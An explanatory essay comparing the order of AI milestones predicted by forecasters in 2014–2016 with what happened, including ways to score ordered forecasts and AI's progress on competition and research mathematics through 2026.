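# How well AI forecasts from 2014–2016 predicted the order of events

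## What did people in 2014–2016 expect to come first?

Between 2014 and 2016, technologists, philosophers, economists and computer scientists made many public predictions about artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these were sequencing forecasts, which predict that one development will arrive before another, regardless of the year. A staged forecast is a sequencing forecast that lays out several steps, usually with the length of time between them, called the gap. Bill Gates, for instance, expected machines to do many jobs first and to become worryingly intelligent a few decades later. The economist Robin Hanson expected software copies of human brains to arrive before programmers designed human-level AI themselves. People who agreed on the order could still differ about the gap by a factor of ten.

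Forecasters in 2014–2016 were writing during a period of fast progress. Deep learning, in which many-layered networks of simple computing units learn patterns from large amounts of data, became the dominant approach to image recognition after a deep network won the field's main contest in 2012. According to the White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* of October 2016, the best program's error rate in that contest fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people, and the pace surprised experts. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. In the week of the first game, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, described to Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take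 Your Job*, how deep learning was already raising revenue from search and advertising.

All of this was narrow AI: systems that do one kind of task. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave chess, the ranking of search results and the transcription of speech as examples in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), and noted that many such systems beat people at their one task while lacking general intelligence. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meant a system at least as capable as a person across the whole range of mental work. The White House committee on technology used roughly that definition and saw "a broad chasm" between the two, in a passage that MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI.)

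Surveys of researchers called human-level AI "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but they defined it differently. In the survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012–13, HLMI could do most professions as well as a typical human. In Katja Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, it could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence meant something more capable than either. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book on the subject, Miles Brundage defined it as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence "in virtually all areas". Müller and Bostrom's survey defined it somewhat less strictly, as a machine that greatly surpasses every human in *most* professions, so a machine could meet their definition and still be worse than people at many jobs.

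### Jobs first, superintelligence decades later

On 28 January 2015, during a public question-and-answer session, a Reddit user asked Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates replied that he was "in the camp that is concerned", according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*, which printed his answer in full. He expected that machines would first do "a lot of jobs for us" and "not be super intelligent", which should be positive "if we manage it well". "A few decades after that", he said, the intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern".

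Gates did not say how many jobs he had in mind, or whether the few decades run from the start or the end of the stage in which machines "do a lot of jobs". He also did not say whether that phrase meant that a well-resourced laboratory could build machines for the work (feasibility) or that employers would be using them at scale (adoption). His answer has no separate stage for human-level AI, which other forecasters treated as central.

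He was more specific about the near term. Design News (2015) reported from the same session that he expected vision, speech understanding and translation to be "very good" within ten years. He also expected robots to have mastered mechanical tasks by then, such as picking fruit or moving a hospital patient, and thought people would use them "very extensively" once they could see and move easily. He expected programming to change later. Asked whether learning to code was still a sensible choice, he called it "safe for now" but said that, as in most fields, this might change "for the next generation".

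The US government held a similar view of the order in 2016, in more cautious language. In its report, the White House predicted that AI's main economic effect in the short term would be to automate tasks that machines could not do before, with the greatest harm to lower-wage jobs. The committee on technology endorsed what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that nobody would achieve general AI "for at least decades". President Obama, in an interview that MIRI quoted, spoke of "three decades, five decades", if ever. In a follow-up in December 2016, the White House expected machines to match or exceed people on more and more tasks over the next 20 years.

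Officials had also asked researchers how people could tell that general AI was approaching. Each answer was in effect a forecast about order, because it implied that the milestone would come before general AI. One proposed milestone was a housecleaning robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine cleaning. Others were a single method that could cover areas that had until then needed several, and success at transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned on one problem to a range of new ones.

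### Routine and manual work first, creative and social work last

Gates had not said which jobs would go first. Two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, gave the most detailed answer. Their working paper, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), used a statistical model to rank 702 American occupations by how likely each was to become automatable. It is slightly older than the other forecasts, but the journal version came out in September 2016 (Frey and Osborne, 2016), so the ranking belongs to the same debate.

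Frey and Osborne's "The Future of Employment" predicted two waves of automation separated by a "technological plateau". In the first wave, computers and robots would replace most workers in transport and logistics, most office and administrative staff, and workers in production. They would also replace a large share of workers in service, sales and construction. Frey and Osborne argued that cashiers and telemarketers need little social intelligence even though they deal with people all day, and that prefabrication would move building work into factories, where conditions vary less. Progress would then slow. Installation, maintenance and repair jobs rank in the middle because they require workers to see and handle irregular objects and work in cramped spaces, and Frey and Osborne expected machines to gain those abilities only gradually.

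The second wave, which included managers, teachers, most health workers, artists, engineers and scientists, would not come until engineers could reproduce creative and social intelligence. Frey and Osborne used mathematicians as an example of the originality that would keep scientific work in human hands, though they allowed that computers might fully replace people in that work in the long run. They also expected risk to differ within professions, with paralegals at high risk and lawyers at low risk. They expected risk to be higher in jobs with lower pay and education levels, so automation in the near future would mainly replace low-skill, low-wage workers.

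The paper became famous for its estimate that 47 percent of US employment was in the high-risk group. The authors attached a loose date to this figure, "perhaps a decade or two", and suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline". They forecast a clear order in which automating jobs would become feasible, but declined to predict how many years engineers would need to get past the plateau between the waves. They also declined to predict how many jobs employers would actually automate, since wages, regulation and public resistance would all affect that.

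### Human-level AI, then perhaps quickly superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) prompted much of the public argument. Its central ordering is of levels of machine intelligence and has little to do with occupations. Human-level machine intelligence comes first, and Bostrom gave it a "fairly sizeable chance" by mid-century, with some chance of its coming much earlier or much later. Superintelligence comes next, "perhaps fairly soon thereafter" in the passage that Brundage quotes. Asked when in his interview that September, Bostrom said "Nobody knows", cited the experts' median estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by mid-century, and asked people to think of the probability as spread across a wide range of dates.

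Bostrom sorted possible takeoffs from human-level AI to superintelligence by speed. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), written for an online reading group on his book, summarised the categories: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he wanted readers to take the faster ones seriously, partly because an AI able to do AI research might improve itself. Stephen Hawking made the same point more starkly in remarks that Quartz quoted, saying that full AI "would take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster.

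Gates's gap and Bostrom's both end at superintelligence, but Gates counted from when machines do many jobs and Bostrom from when they reach human level. Both could be right if several decades of job automation led up to human-level AI and superintelligence followed within months.

Critics often remarked that people who worried about superintelligence, such as the philosopher Bostrom, did not build AI. The blogger Scott Alexander collected counterexamples in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), and some of them predict an order of events. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had predicted an AI boom around 2020 and then a decade of rapid progress. He expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, though "many people won't accept that this has happened", and thought things would "get really crazy" at some point between 2025 and 2040. In older remarks, David McAllester, a machine-learning professor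 in Chicago, predicted that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became helpful. A computer that could build a better version of itself, and repeat the process, would come later. McAllester thought machines would need this self-improvement before they could do everything people can, whereas in Bostrom's takeoff the steepest improvement comes after human-level ability.

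### General AI too remote to plan for

Ng thought this whole discussion premature. In a 2015 interview with the news site Fusion, now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might become a real problem "hundreds of years from now", maybe thousands, and he saw no productive way to work on it yet. (Siegel (2015) linked to the interview on the robotics site Robohub on 27 February of that year.) He repeated the comparison at a conference on 9 March 2016, where Higginbotham heard him apply it to "killer robots", and again in a written answer about "evil superintelligence" on the question-and-answer site Quora, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*

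Ng based his argument on how machines learned at the time. Translation systems had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". This was his answer when the interviewer asked about sentient machines in 40 years' time, and he gave no date. He thought computers would one day be able to do creative work, though that too "might be hundreds of years from now".

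Ng, like Gates, expected job losses to come first. He told Fusion that machines might displace workers in all kinds of fields much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. At the 2016 conference he said of AI that "it will replace jobs in the next couple of years", mentioned farming and the reading of medical images among the areas it would enter, and proposed paying displaced people to study. Gates put decades between the stages and counted himself among the concerned, while Ng allowed for centuries and saw nothing useful to do about the later stage.

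The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, took a similar position. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which Robohub carried on 11 November, he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought that, with spectacular luck, AI might have "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years. Meanwhile, he expected useful robots to become abundant in homes, shops, farms, offices and hospitals.

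Brooks gave reasons for the order. Deep learning could label a picture of a cat, he wrote, but it gave a machine no grasp of what a cat is and no goals of its own. To be dangerous on purpose, an AI would need intentions, a direct understanding of the world, dexterous hands or other tools that could outdo people's, and enough insight into humans to outwit them. He thought each of these was harder than getting a winged machine to land on a branch as a bird does. Engineers had managed that only recently, after more than a century of powered flight, and had needed new mathematics as well as faster computers. He estimated that the whole list would take "most likely, centuries", although the same essay calls the timescale of AI "a completely open question" and cites an analysis of 95 earlier predictions in which experts did no better than anyone else. His *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads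 Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger* (2015) also argues against judging AI's prospects by what a system appears to do.

Other AI researchers shared Ng's and Brooks's doubts. In responses to the White House that MIRI excerpted, Stephen Smith, writing for the main association of AI researchers, reported that most of them were sceptical about superintelligent AI. Sven Koenig, writing for the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, called superhuman general intelligence "decades away" and possibly unattainable. Koenig and Brooks both used their timelines as reasons for calm, but "decades" and "centuries" are very different forecasts.

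### Brain emulation before designed AI

Unlike the other forecasters, Hanson expected the first cheap human-level AI to be an emulation, or "em". An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, made by scanning the brain in fine detail and simulating its cells. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said ems might arrive within roughly the next century. In Fox Business' *Humans, Your Organic Forms Will Soon Be Obsolete*, he estimated that designed AI, the kind that Ng and Legg were building, would take two to four centuries at the pace so far. He also predicted in *The Age of Em* (2016) that when ems arrive, other AI will be "less than halfway" to human-level abilities.

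Gates and Hanson also differed on when machines would take over human work. Gates expected machines to do a lot of it well before they were very intelligent. Hanson expected ems, already as capable as the people they copied, to push all humans into retirement soon after they appeared. The transition might take only five years. Because ems would typically run at about a thousand times human speed, their era might last "only a year or two" by the ordinary calendar, and Hanson did not claim to know what would follow.

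### The orderings side by side

These forecasts do not all use the same milestones, and several give the time from the date of writing instead of the time between two stages. The last column keeps each forecaster's own terms.

| Who | When | What comes first | What comes later | Stated gap or horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | January 2015 | Machines do many jobs without being superintelligent | Intelligence strong enough to be a concern | "A few decades" |
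| Frey and Osborne | September 2013; journal version September 2016 | Transport, office and production work, with many service and sales jobs | Work that needs creative or social intelligence | A plateau of unstated length; first wave in "perhaps a decade or two" |
| White House | October 2016 | Automation of more tasks, with lower-wage jobs hit hardest | General AI | "At least decades" from 2016 |
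| Bostrom | 2014 | Human-level AI, with a sizeable chance by mid-century | Superintelligence | "Perhaps fairly soon thereafter"; decades or longer not excluded |
| Legg | Quoted in 2015 | Human-level AI in the mid-2020s | Things "get really crazy" | Some time from 2025 to 2040 |
| Ng | February 2015 and March 2016 | Job losses, starting "in the next couple of years" | AI that could turn evil | Maybe hundreds of years from 2015, maybe thousands |
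| Brooks | November 2014 | Useful robots everywhere; with great luck, lizard-like intentions within 30 years | AI that understands people well enough to outwit them | "Most likely, centuries" from 2014 |
| Hanson | 2016 | Brain emulations, within roughly a century | Designed human-level AI | Less than halfway there when emulations arrive; two to four centuries from 2016 at the past pace |

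## How can a forecast about order be scored?

A forecaster can predict the order of events correctly even when the dates are wrong. Suppose that in 2015 someone expected event X in 2025 and event Y in 2045, but X came in 2018 and Y in 2022. The order was right, but X came 7 years early and Y 23 years early, and the gap between them was 4 years instead of 20. A forecaster can also get the order wrong when the dates are nearly right. If the forecaster expected X in 2025 and Y in 2026, but Y came in 2025 and X in 2026, each date was off by only a year.

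Wrong dates and a wrong order cause different problems for someone planning ahead. People who rely on an order often treat the earlier event as a warning. A government might decide, for example, to prepare for superintelligence once machines have taken over many jobs. If only the dates are wrong, the warning still comes first, though perhaps sooner than the government expected. If the order is wrong, superintelligence could arrive while the government is still waiting. Wrong dates can leave too little time to prepare. A retraining scheme that takes ten years to build won't help people who lose their jobs in five. Even a correct order helps little if the gap between the two events is much shorter than expected.

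Forecasters seem to get dates wrong often. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, and it attributed the misses to "Timing, more than direction". In 2018, for instance, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. It marked that as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of export controls.

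### Scoring probabilities: the Brier score

The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities were from what happened. Each event counts as 1 if it happened by the deadline and 0 if it did not. The scorer subtracts that number from the stated probability and squares the result. The forecaster's score is the average of these squares over all the events, and lower is better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
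|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 80% | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |

The forecaster scores 0.025 on average if the 80% event happens and the 10% event does not, and 0.725 if the reverse happens. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline. A low score can also come from easy questions, where anyone can do well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen.

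The Brier score does not measure order directly. Suppose a forecaster gives four events chances of 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% of happening by 2026, and all four happen in that order. The ranking is perfect, but the score is about 0.71, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

One way around this is to ask for the probability that one event will come before another, and score that. Another is to shuffle the forecasts and see how much the score changes. Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 survey of researchers, randomly reassigned its dates among the 32 tasks, and the score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. Shuffling changes only which date goes with which task, so the difference gives a rough idea of how much the researchers' ordering contributed to the score.

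Both methods need probabilities, and most public forecasts from 2014–2016 didn't include any. Gates's answer on Reddit, for example, contained only an order and a rough gap in time between events.

### Scoring the order itself: Kendall's rank correlation

Kendall's rank correlation needs only an order. The scorer takes every possible pair of events and checks whether the two came in the predicted order. Pairs that did are concordant, and pairs that came the other way round are discordant. The score is

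(concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ all pairs.

A perfect ordering scores 1 and a fully reversed one −1. Random guesses average 0.

In an invented example, a forecaster expects four events in the order A, B, C, D. B happens first, then A, then C, and D has not happened yet. Four events make six pairs. The forecaster got A and B the wrong way round, but was right about A and C and B and C. The three pairs that include D also count as correct, because D can only come after the other events. Five pairs are correct and one is wrong, so the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

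Now suppose that C has not happened either, so the pair of C and D is undecided. The final score will be 0.67 if C comes first and 0.33 if D does. A scorer who wants a number today can leave the pair out, which gives (4 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.60.

Medical statisticians have the same problem when they check whether the patients with the highest predicted risk fall ill first. In *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data*, White and Rapsomaniki (2014) describe a common solution, which is to count a pair of patients only if the first event in the pair was observed. They warn that this can bias the result, because two low-risk patients often both stay well and so are not counted. With AI forecasts, the uncounted pairs are those between distant stages, which may be the ones planners care about most.

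Ties cause a smaller problem. In the medians that Levermore lists, 15 of the 32 tasks reach a 50% chance on the same date, ten years after the survey, so the medians don't rank those 15 against each other. White and Rapsomaniki give a tied prediction half credit.

Kendall's score ignores the size of an error, so swapping two events that happened a week apart counts the same as swapping two that happened thirty years apart. When there are few events, a random guess can also score well. Four events can come in 24 orders, and 4 of those would score 0.67 or better, so a random guess does at least that well one time in six. Many of the forecasts from 2014–2016 have only two stages, which a random guess puts in the right order half the time, so getting the order right is weak evidence of skill on its own.

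### Three readings of "AI can do X"

Scoring a predicted order requires first deciding when each event happened. A statement such as "AI can translate" or "AI can drive a truck" has at least three possible dates.

The earliest date for a milestone is usually when it becomes feasible. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs would need less than a year to build a system that does it, whether or not it chose to. For human-level AI, the survey told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Outsiders find feasibility hard to check, because a lab may be able to build a system and never do so, or build one and keep it secret. Levermore therefore counted only what labs had publicly shown, which could make his dates too late but not too early.

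Adoption means that employers and customers use AI for the task at scale. The AI company Anthropic (2025) reported that 40% of US employees said they used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. That figure does not show how much of their work the AI did. Estimates for firms vary widely, partly because researchers define adoption differently, according to *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026). One of its examples is the accounting firm KPMG, which bought an AI assistant that its competitors can also buy and made it valuable by connecting it to KPMG's own archive. That could count as adopting AI, changing how the firm works, or something in between.

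The remaining reading is a measurable effect on jobs, such as lower employment, pay or hiring. This can give a different answer from adoption, even for the same occupations. TechInformed reported that two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, studied the occupations most exposed to generative AI. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in those occupations since ChatGPT's release, but they did find tentative signs of slower hiring among people aged 22 to 25.

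The order of two events can depend on whether they are compared by feasibility, adoption or effect on jobs. Suppose labs are first able to build a system that reads medical scans in 2020, and one that writes advertisements in 2022. Hospitals have to wait for regulators and don't use the scan system widely until 2030, while advertising agencies adopt the other system in 2023. Scans come first by feasibility, but advertisements come first by adoption. If hospitals then hire fewer radiologists, while the agencies keep their staff and produce more advertisements, scans come first by effect on jobs.

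Forecasters disagree about how long these delays will be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes both sides. People who expect slow adoption say regulation, legal liability and the work of reorganising firms would hold AI back however capable it became. Those who expect fast adoption point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and argue that more capable systems could help solve the problems of putting them to use.

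The delay between feasibility and adoption matters most when a scorer applies different tests to different stages. If "machines do many jobs" means that employers have adopted the machines, but "superintelligence" means only that a lab could build it, then a forecast of "jobs first" is more likely to fail than if feasibility were the test for both, because only the jobs stage has to wait for adoption.

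### Gates's forecast as three claims

Gates's answer combines claims that could turn out differently, so it is better to score them separately.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many jobs go before AI is intelligent enough to be a concern | Machines do most of the work in many occupations while AI still falls short of the chosen test for worrying intelligence | AI passes that test while people still do most of the work in nearly all occupations |
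| Machines are not superintelligent when they do those jobs | More limited systems take over the work | Machines take over the work only once superintelligence exists |
| The gap is a few decades | Two decades or more pass between the stages | Worrying intelligence arrives within a few years of the jobs stage |

Gates could be wrong about the order but right that the machines doing the jobs were not superintelligent. This could happen if AI became intelligent enough to be a concern, without being superintelligent, before it did many jobs. There would then be no gap of the kind he described to measure.

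Gates gave a little more detail a week before the Reddit session, in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy quoted in *Bill Gates*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He worried that AI might replace labour fast enough "to change work policies" or affect the creation of new jobs. He did not expect this to be "a dramatic problem in the next ten years", but thought it could be one in 20 to 30. This suggests that he was thinking of effects on jobs and would not have been surprised to see few such effects by 2025. It does not establish when the few decades start, because machines could do a lot of jobs well before this caused a dramatic problem.

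The end of the gap is just as unclear. It cannot be when people start to worry, because Gates was already worried in 2015. In the interview, he described the longer-term problem as "strong AI" that controls resources and has goals that conflict with people's. AI could meet that description without being superintelligent, so this test could give a shorter gap than one that requires superintelligence.

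Even if the jobs stage had begun on the day Gates answered, a gap of two decades would not end until January 2035. Events before then can count against the gap claim but cannot confirm it.

### How judgements of old forecasts go wrong

Vague terms can make even careful surveys hard to score. Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that they should perhaps have explained "most professions" in their definition of human-level AI, since it could mean most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. A machine that could do a few very common jobs might fit the second meaning but not the first. The definition also compared machines with a "typical human", and one expert told them that he or she could not say what that was. Another, in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, found it much harder to choose a number such as 90% than a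 word such as "high", but a word can't be used in a Brier score until someone assigns it a number.

Hindsight makes vague forecasts harder to score fairly. Someone who knows what happened can easily read an old forecast in the way that fits the outcome, or see the outcome as more obvious than it was. A scorer impressed by today's chatbots might decide that "do a lot of jobs for us" includes helping people with their jobs, while a scorer who looks at employment figures might require that AI replace workers. The best protection is to write down the test before looking at the outcome. It is too late to do that for forecasts from 2015, but a scorer can still show how much the result depends on judgement. Levermore did this for the 2016 survey by giving a range of 7 to 15 tasks achieved alongside his count of 10.

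The forecasts people remember are also a poor sample of the forecasts people made. Quartz printed Gates's answer about superintelligence but not his predictions for the next ten years, which Design News reported from the same session. Those predictions, about machines that understand speech, pick fruit and move hospital patients, are easier to check because they have a deadline. Judging Gates by his most famous answer leaves out much of the evidence about how well he forecasts. Judging many forecasters this way overrepresents striking successes and embarrassing failures.

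Surveys avoid part of this problem because they record every answer in advance, but people still choose whether to respond. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of the people invited from conferences on general AI replied, compared with 10% of the members of a Greek AI association. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had a response rate of 21% and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and region between people who replied and people who did not. That makes a large bias from those traits unlikely, though the two groups could still have held different views about AI.

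Definitions can also change between a forecast and its scoring. The 2016 survey asked when tasks would be feasible, whereas *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked when they would be "achieved and made public". A researcher could answer the second question with a later date without having changed their mind.

Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk has gone through a change of this kind. Coelli and Borland (2019) treated the study as a prediction about jobs over the next ten or so years and called its predictions "anything but accurate". The Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work* gives the study's own side: "Our study wasn't even a prediction". On that account, the 47% described what technology could do and had nothing to do with the pace of automation.

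Frey and Osborne attached a loose timeline to their ranking, which makes it a forecast of when automation would become feasible, and in what order. They did not forecast adoption, so employment figures alone cannot prove them wrong.

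## Did AI researchers rank tasks correctly in 2016?

Most forecasters of 2014–2016 put only two or three events in order, so they could easily have been right by luck. The machine-learning researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 are easier to test. They estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, which gives 496 pairs to compare, and they put some pairs decades apart. The typical researcher expected robots to have an even chance of folding laundry as well as a shop employee by about the end of 2021, and AI to have an even chance of routinely proving publishable theorems by 2066.

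The researchers were about right on how many milestones AI would reach in the first six and a half years, but much less accurate about which ones it would reach. Their worst mistake was ranking mathematics last.

### How the survey worked

Grace and colleagues invited the researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, to take a survey. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The questions covered when each milestone would be feasible for a leading lab, as well as human-level AI and the automation of a few occupations.

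According to AI Impacts, each researcher saw a random four of the 32 milestones, and between 24 and 52 people considered each one. Because the ranking comes from comparing different people's answers, a few unusually optimistic respondents could move a milestone several places up the list.

The milestones also required AI to meet very different standards. In translation, AI had only to match someone who speaks both languages but has no skill as a translator. In the 5 km race, a two-legged robot had to beat the fastest human runners through city streets. A milestone's rank therefore depends on both the standard Grace and colleagues chose and how hard researchers thought the field was.

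The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. Some researchers gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two wordings should produce the same forecast, but the first produced earlier dates. Based on the median answers, 28 of the 32 milestones had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years under the first wording, compared with 16 under the second. Grace and colleagues combined the two sets of answers and reported that researchers expected 20 of the 32 to be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in June 2026.

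The order of the forecasts depended on how the question was worded. Researchers asked for a number of years expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 7 years and a robot to assemble any LEGO set in 10. Researchers asked for probabilities gave the LEGO robot a 57.5% chance within ten years and the essay only 25%. The first group had the right order, since AI was writing good essays by 2023 and no robot had publicly met the LEGO standard at the start of that year. Because the two groups disagreed, it is hard to say which order AI researchers as a whole expected. The rest of this comparison uses medians from the question about years, which is also the version that has been scored.

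### The 2023 score

Levermore checked the milestones in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Because "feasible" means that a lab could build the system within a year, he allowed a year's delay and estimated by eye that the researchers had expected about 9 milestones to become feasible in the first five and a half years. He judged that 10 had happened by the time he checked.

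The ten tasks were varied. AI could win at poker, sort unfamiliar images into classes, and turn a short video of a scene into a realistic video of it from another angle. It could transcribe speech, sort very long lists of numbers and write simple Python code. It could also answer three kinds of factual question and explain a game-playing program's moves to a layperson.

To calculate a Brier score, Levermore gave each milestone the highest of the three probabilities whose date had passed, or 10% if none had. That put 24 milestones at 10%, seven at 50% and one, poker, at 90%. The average score was 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would score.

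He also tried changing the pace of the forecasts. The researchers would have scored about 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it to take two-thirds as long. Neither change affects the order of the tasks, so these scores support the researchers' overall sense of pace but don't show whether they ranked the tasks correctly.

On the AI Impacts blog, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) still gives the score as 0.19, but the correct figure is 0.21. According to an edit note on the LessWrong copy, Levermore changed two verdicts on 3 March 2023, two days after publication. He changed the computer game StarCraft from met to not met, and explaining a program's moves from not met to met, so the total stayed at 10.

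Only one of those changes affected the average score. The researchers had given StarCraft a 50% chance, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. They had given the explanation task a 10% chance, so its score rose from 0.01 to 0.81. That raised the average over the 32 milestones by 0.025, which is the whole difference between the two versions.

### How much of the score came from the order?

When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. He concluded that people should trust the researchers slightly more on which areas of AI would progress fastest. If the researchers knew which tasks would come first, their forecasts should score better than most shuffled versions, but Levermore tried only one, which is too few to tell.

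By chance, his single shuffle scored worse than most. The average across all possible shuffles of his published forecasts and verdicts is 0.27, and only about one in six scores 0.31 or worse.

About one shuffle in nine scores 0.21 or better, so researchers with no idea of the order could fairly often have done as well as the real ones. With Levermore's original verdicts, the figure would have been about one in 36. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on whether AI could explain a game-playing program's moves in early 2023, which reasonable people could dispute.

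Someone in 2016 who expected 9 of the 32 milestones by early 2023, but had no view about which, would have given each a 28% chance. That person would have scored 0.22, almost exactly the same as the researchers.

The Brier score is a crude measure of order, especially here, because 24 of the 32 milestones ended up with the same 10% probability. Comparing the milestones' median dates in pairs uses more of the information. Matching each of the 10 met milestones with each of the 22 unmet ones gives 220 pairs. The researchers had given the met milestone the earlier median date in 105 pairs, the later date in 57, and the same date in 58. With half credit for ties, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

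Much of that small advantage came from four milestones that the researchers had placed at least 20 years away: deciphering a newly discovered language from one parallel text, writing a bestseller, matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition, and proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. AI had reached none of them by February 2023. Without those four, the researchers' success rate falls to 52%, close to chance.

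### Competition mathematics

The Putnam is an annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The milestone was for AI to perform as well as the best human entrants, and the median researcher gave it a 50% chance of doing so by 2051.

AI also caught up quickly at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI system attempted the problems under the students' time limits and without internet access. It solved five of the six and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal, as Scientific American reported. A Google DeepMind system got the same score. Twenty-six of the 630 human contestants did better. A year later, several AI systems scored a perfect 42.

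AI has almost certainly met the Putnam milestone, about 25 years before the median date. Putnam problems require more advanced mathematics than Olympiad problems, but they have known solutions and students have to finish them in a day. By autumn 2026 AI was solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so it would be very surprising if the same systems could not match the best undergraduates.

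### Proving new theorems

The theorem milestone had the latest median of all, at 50 years. It is demanding because it requires AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that the top mathematics journals of 2016 would have published, "including generating the theorems to prove".

AI now clearly proves theorems of that quality. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, traces the change over six months. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. It released hundreds of results at once in October, and the Riemann hypothesis was solved in November.

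The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, which determine how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from the predicted number. One of OpenAI's October papers had proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to roughly *x* to the power 7/8. The full hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2, which reduces that limit to roughly the square root of *x*.

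Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. He wrote its 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed the proof.

The Riemann proof is the most impressive result, but it is not the best evidence that AI works autonomously, because Alpöge describes it as a collaboration. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account at length. Alpöge, a strong mathematician, chose the direction. He had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and he looked for the right equivalent in the real problem. Claude then did much of the hardest work and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

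OpenAI's October release fits "autonomously" better. OpenAI told reporters that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The paper on the zeros of the zeta function did not follow the usual procedure and probably took far more computing.

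Mathematicians outside the company describe the same change. In September, the Toronto mathematician Litt wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions", three years after they had been unable to add two numbers reliably. Etingof and Gerovitch, both at MIT, judged in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models could produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

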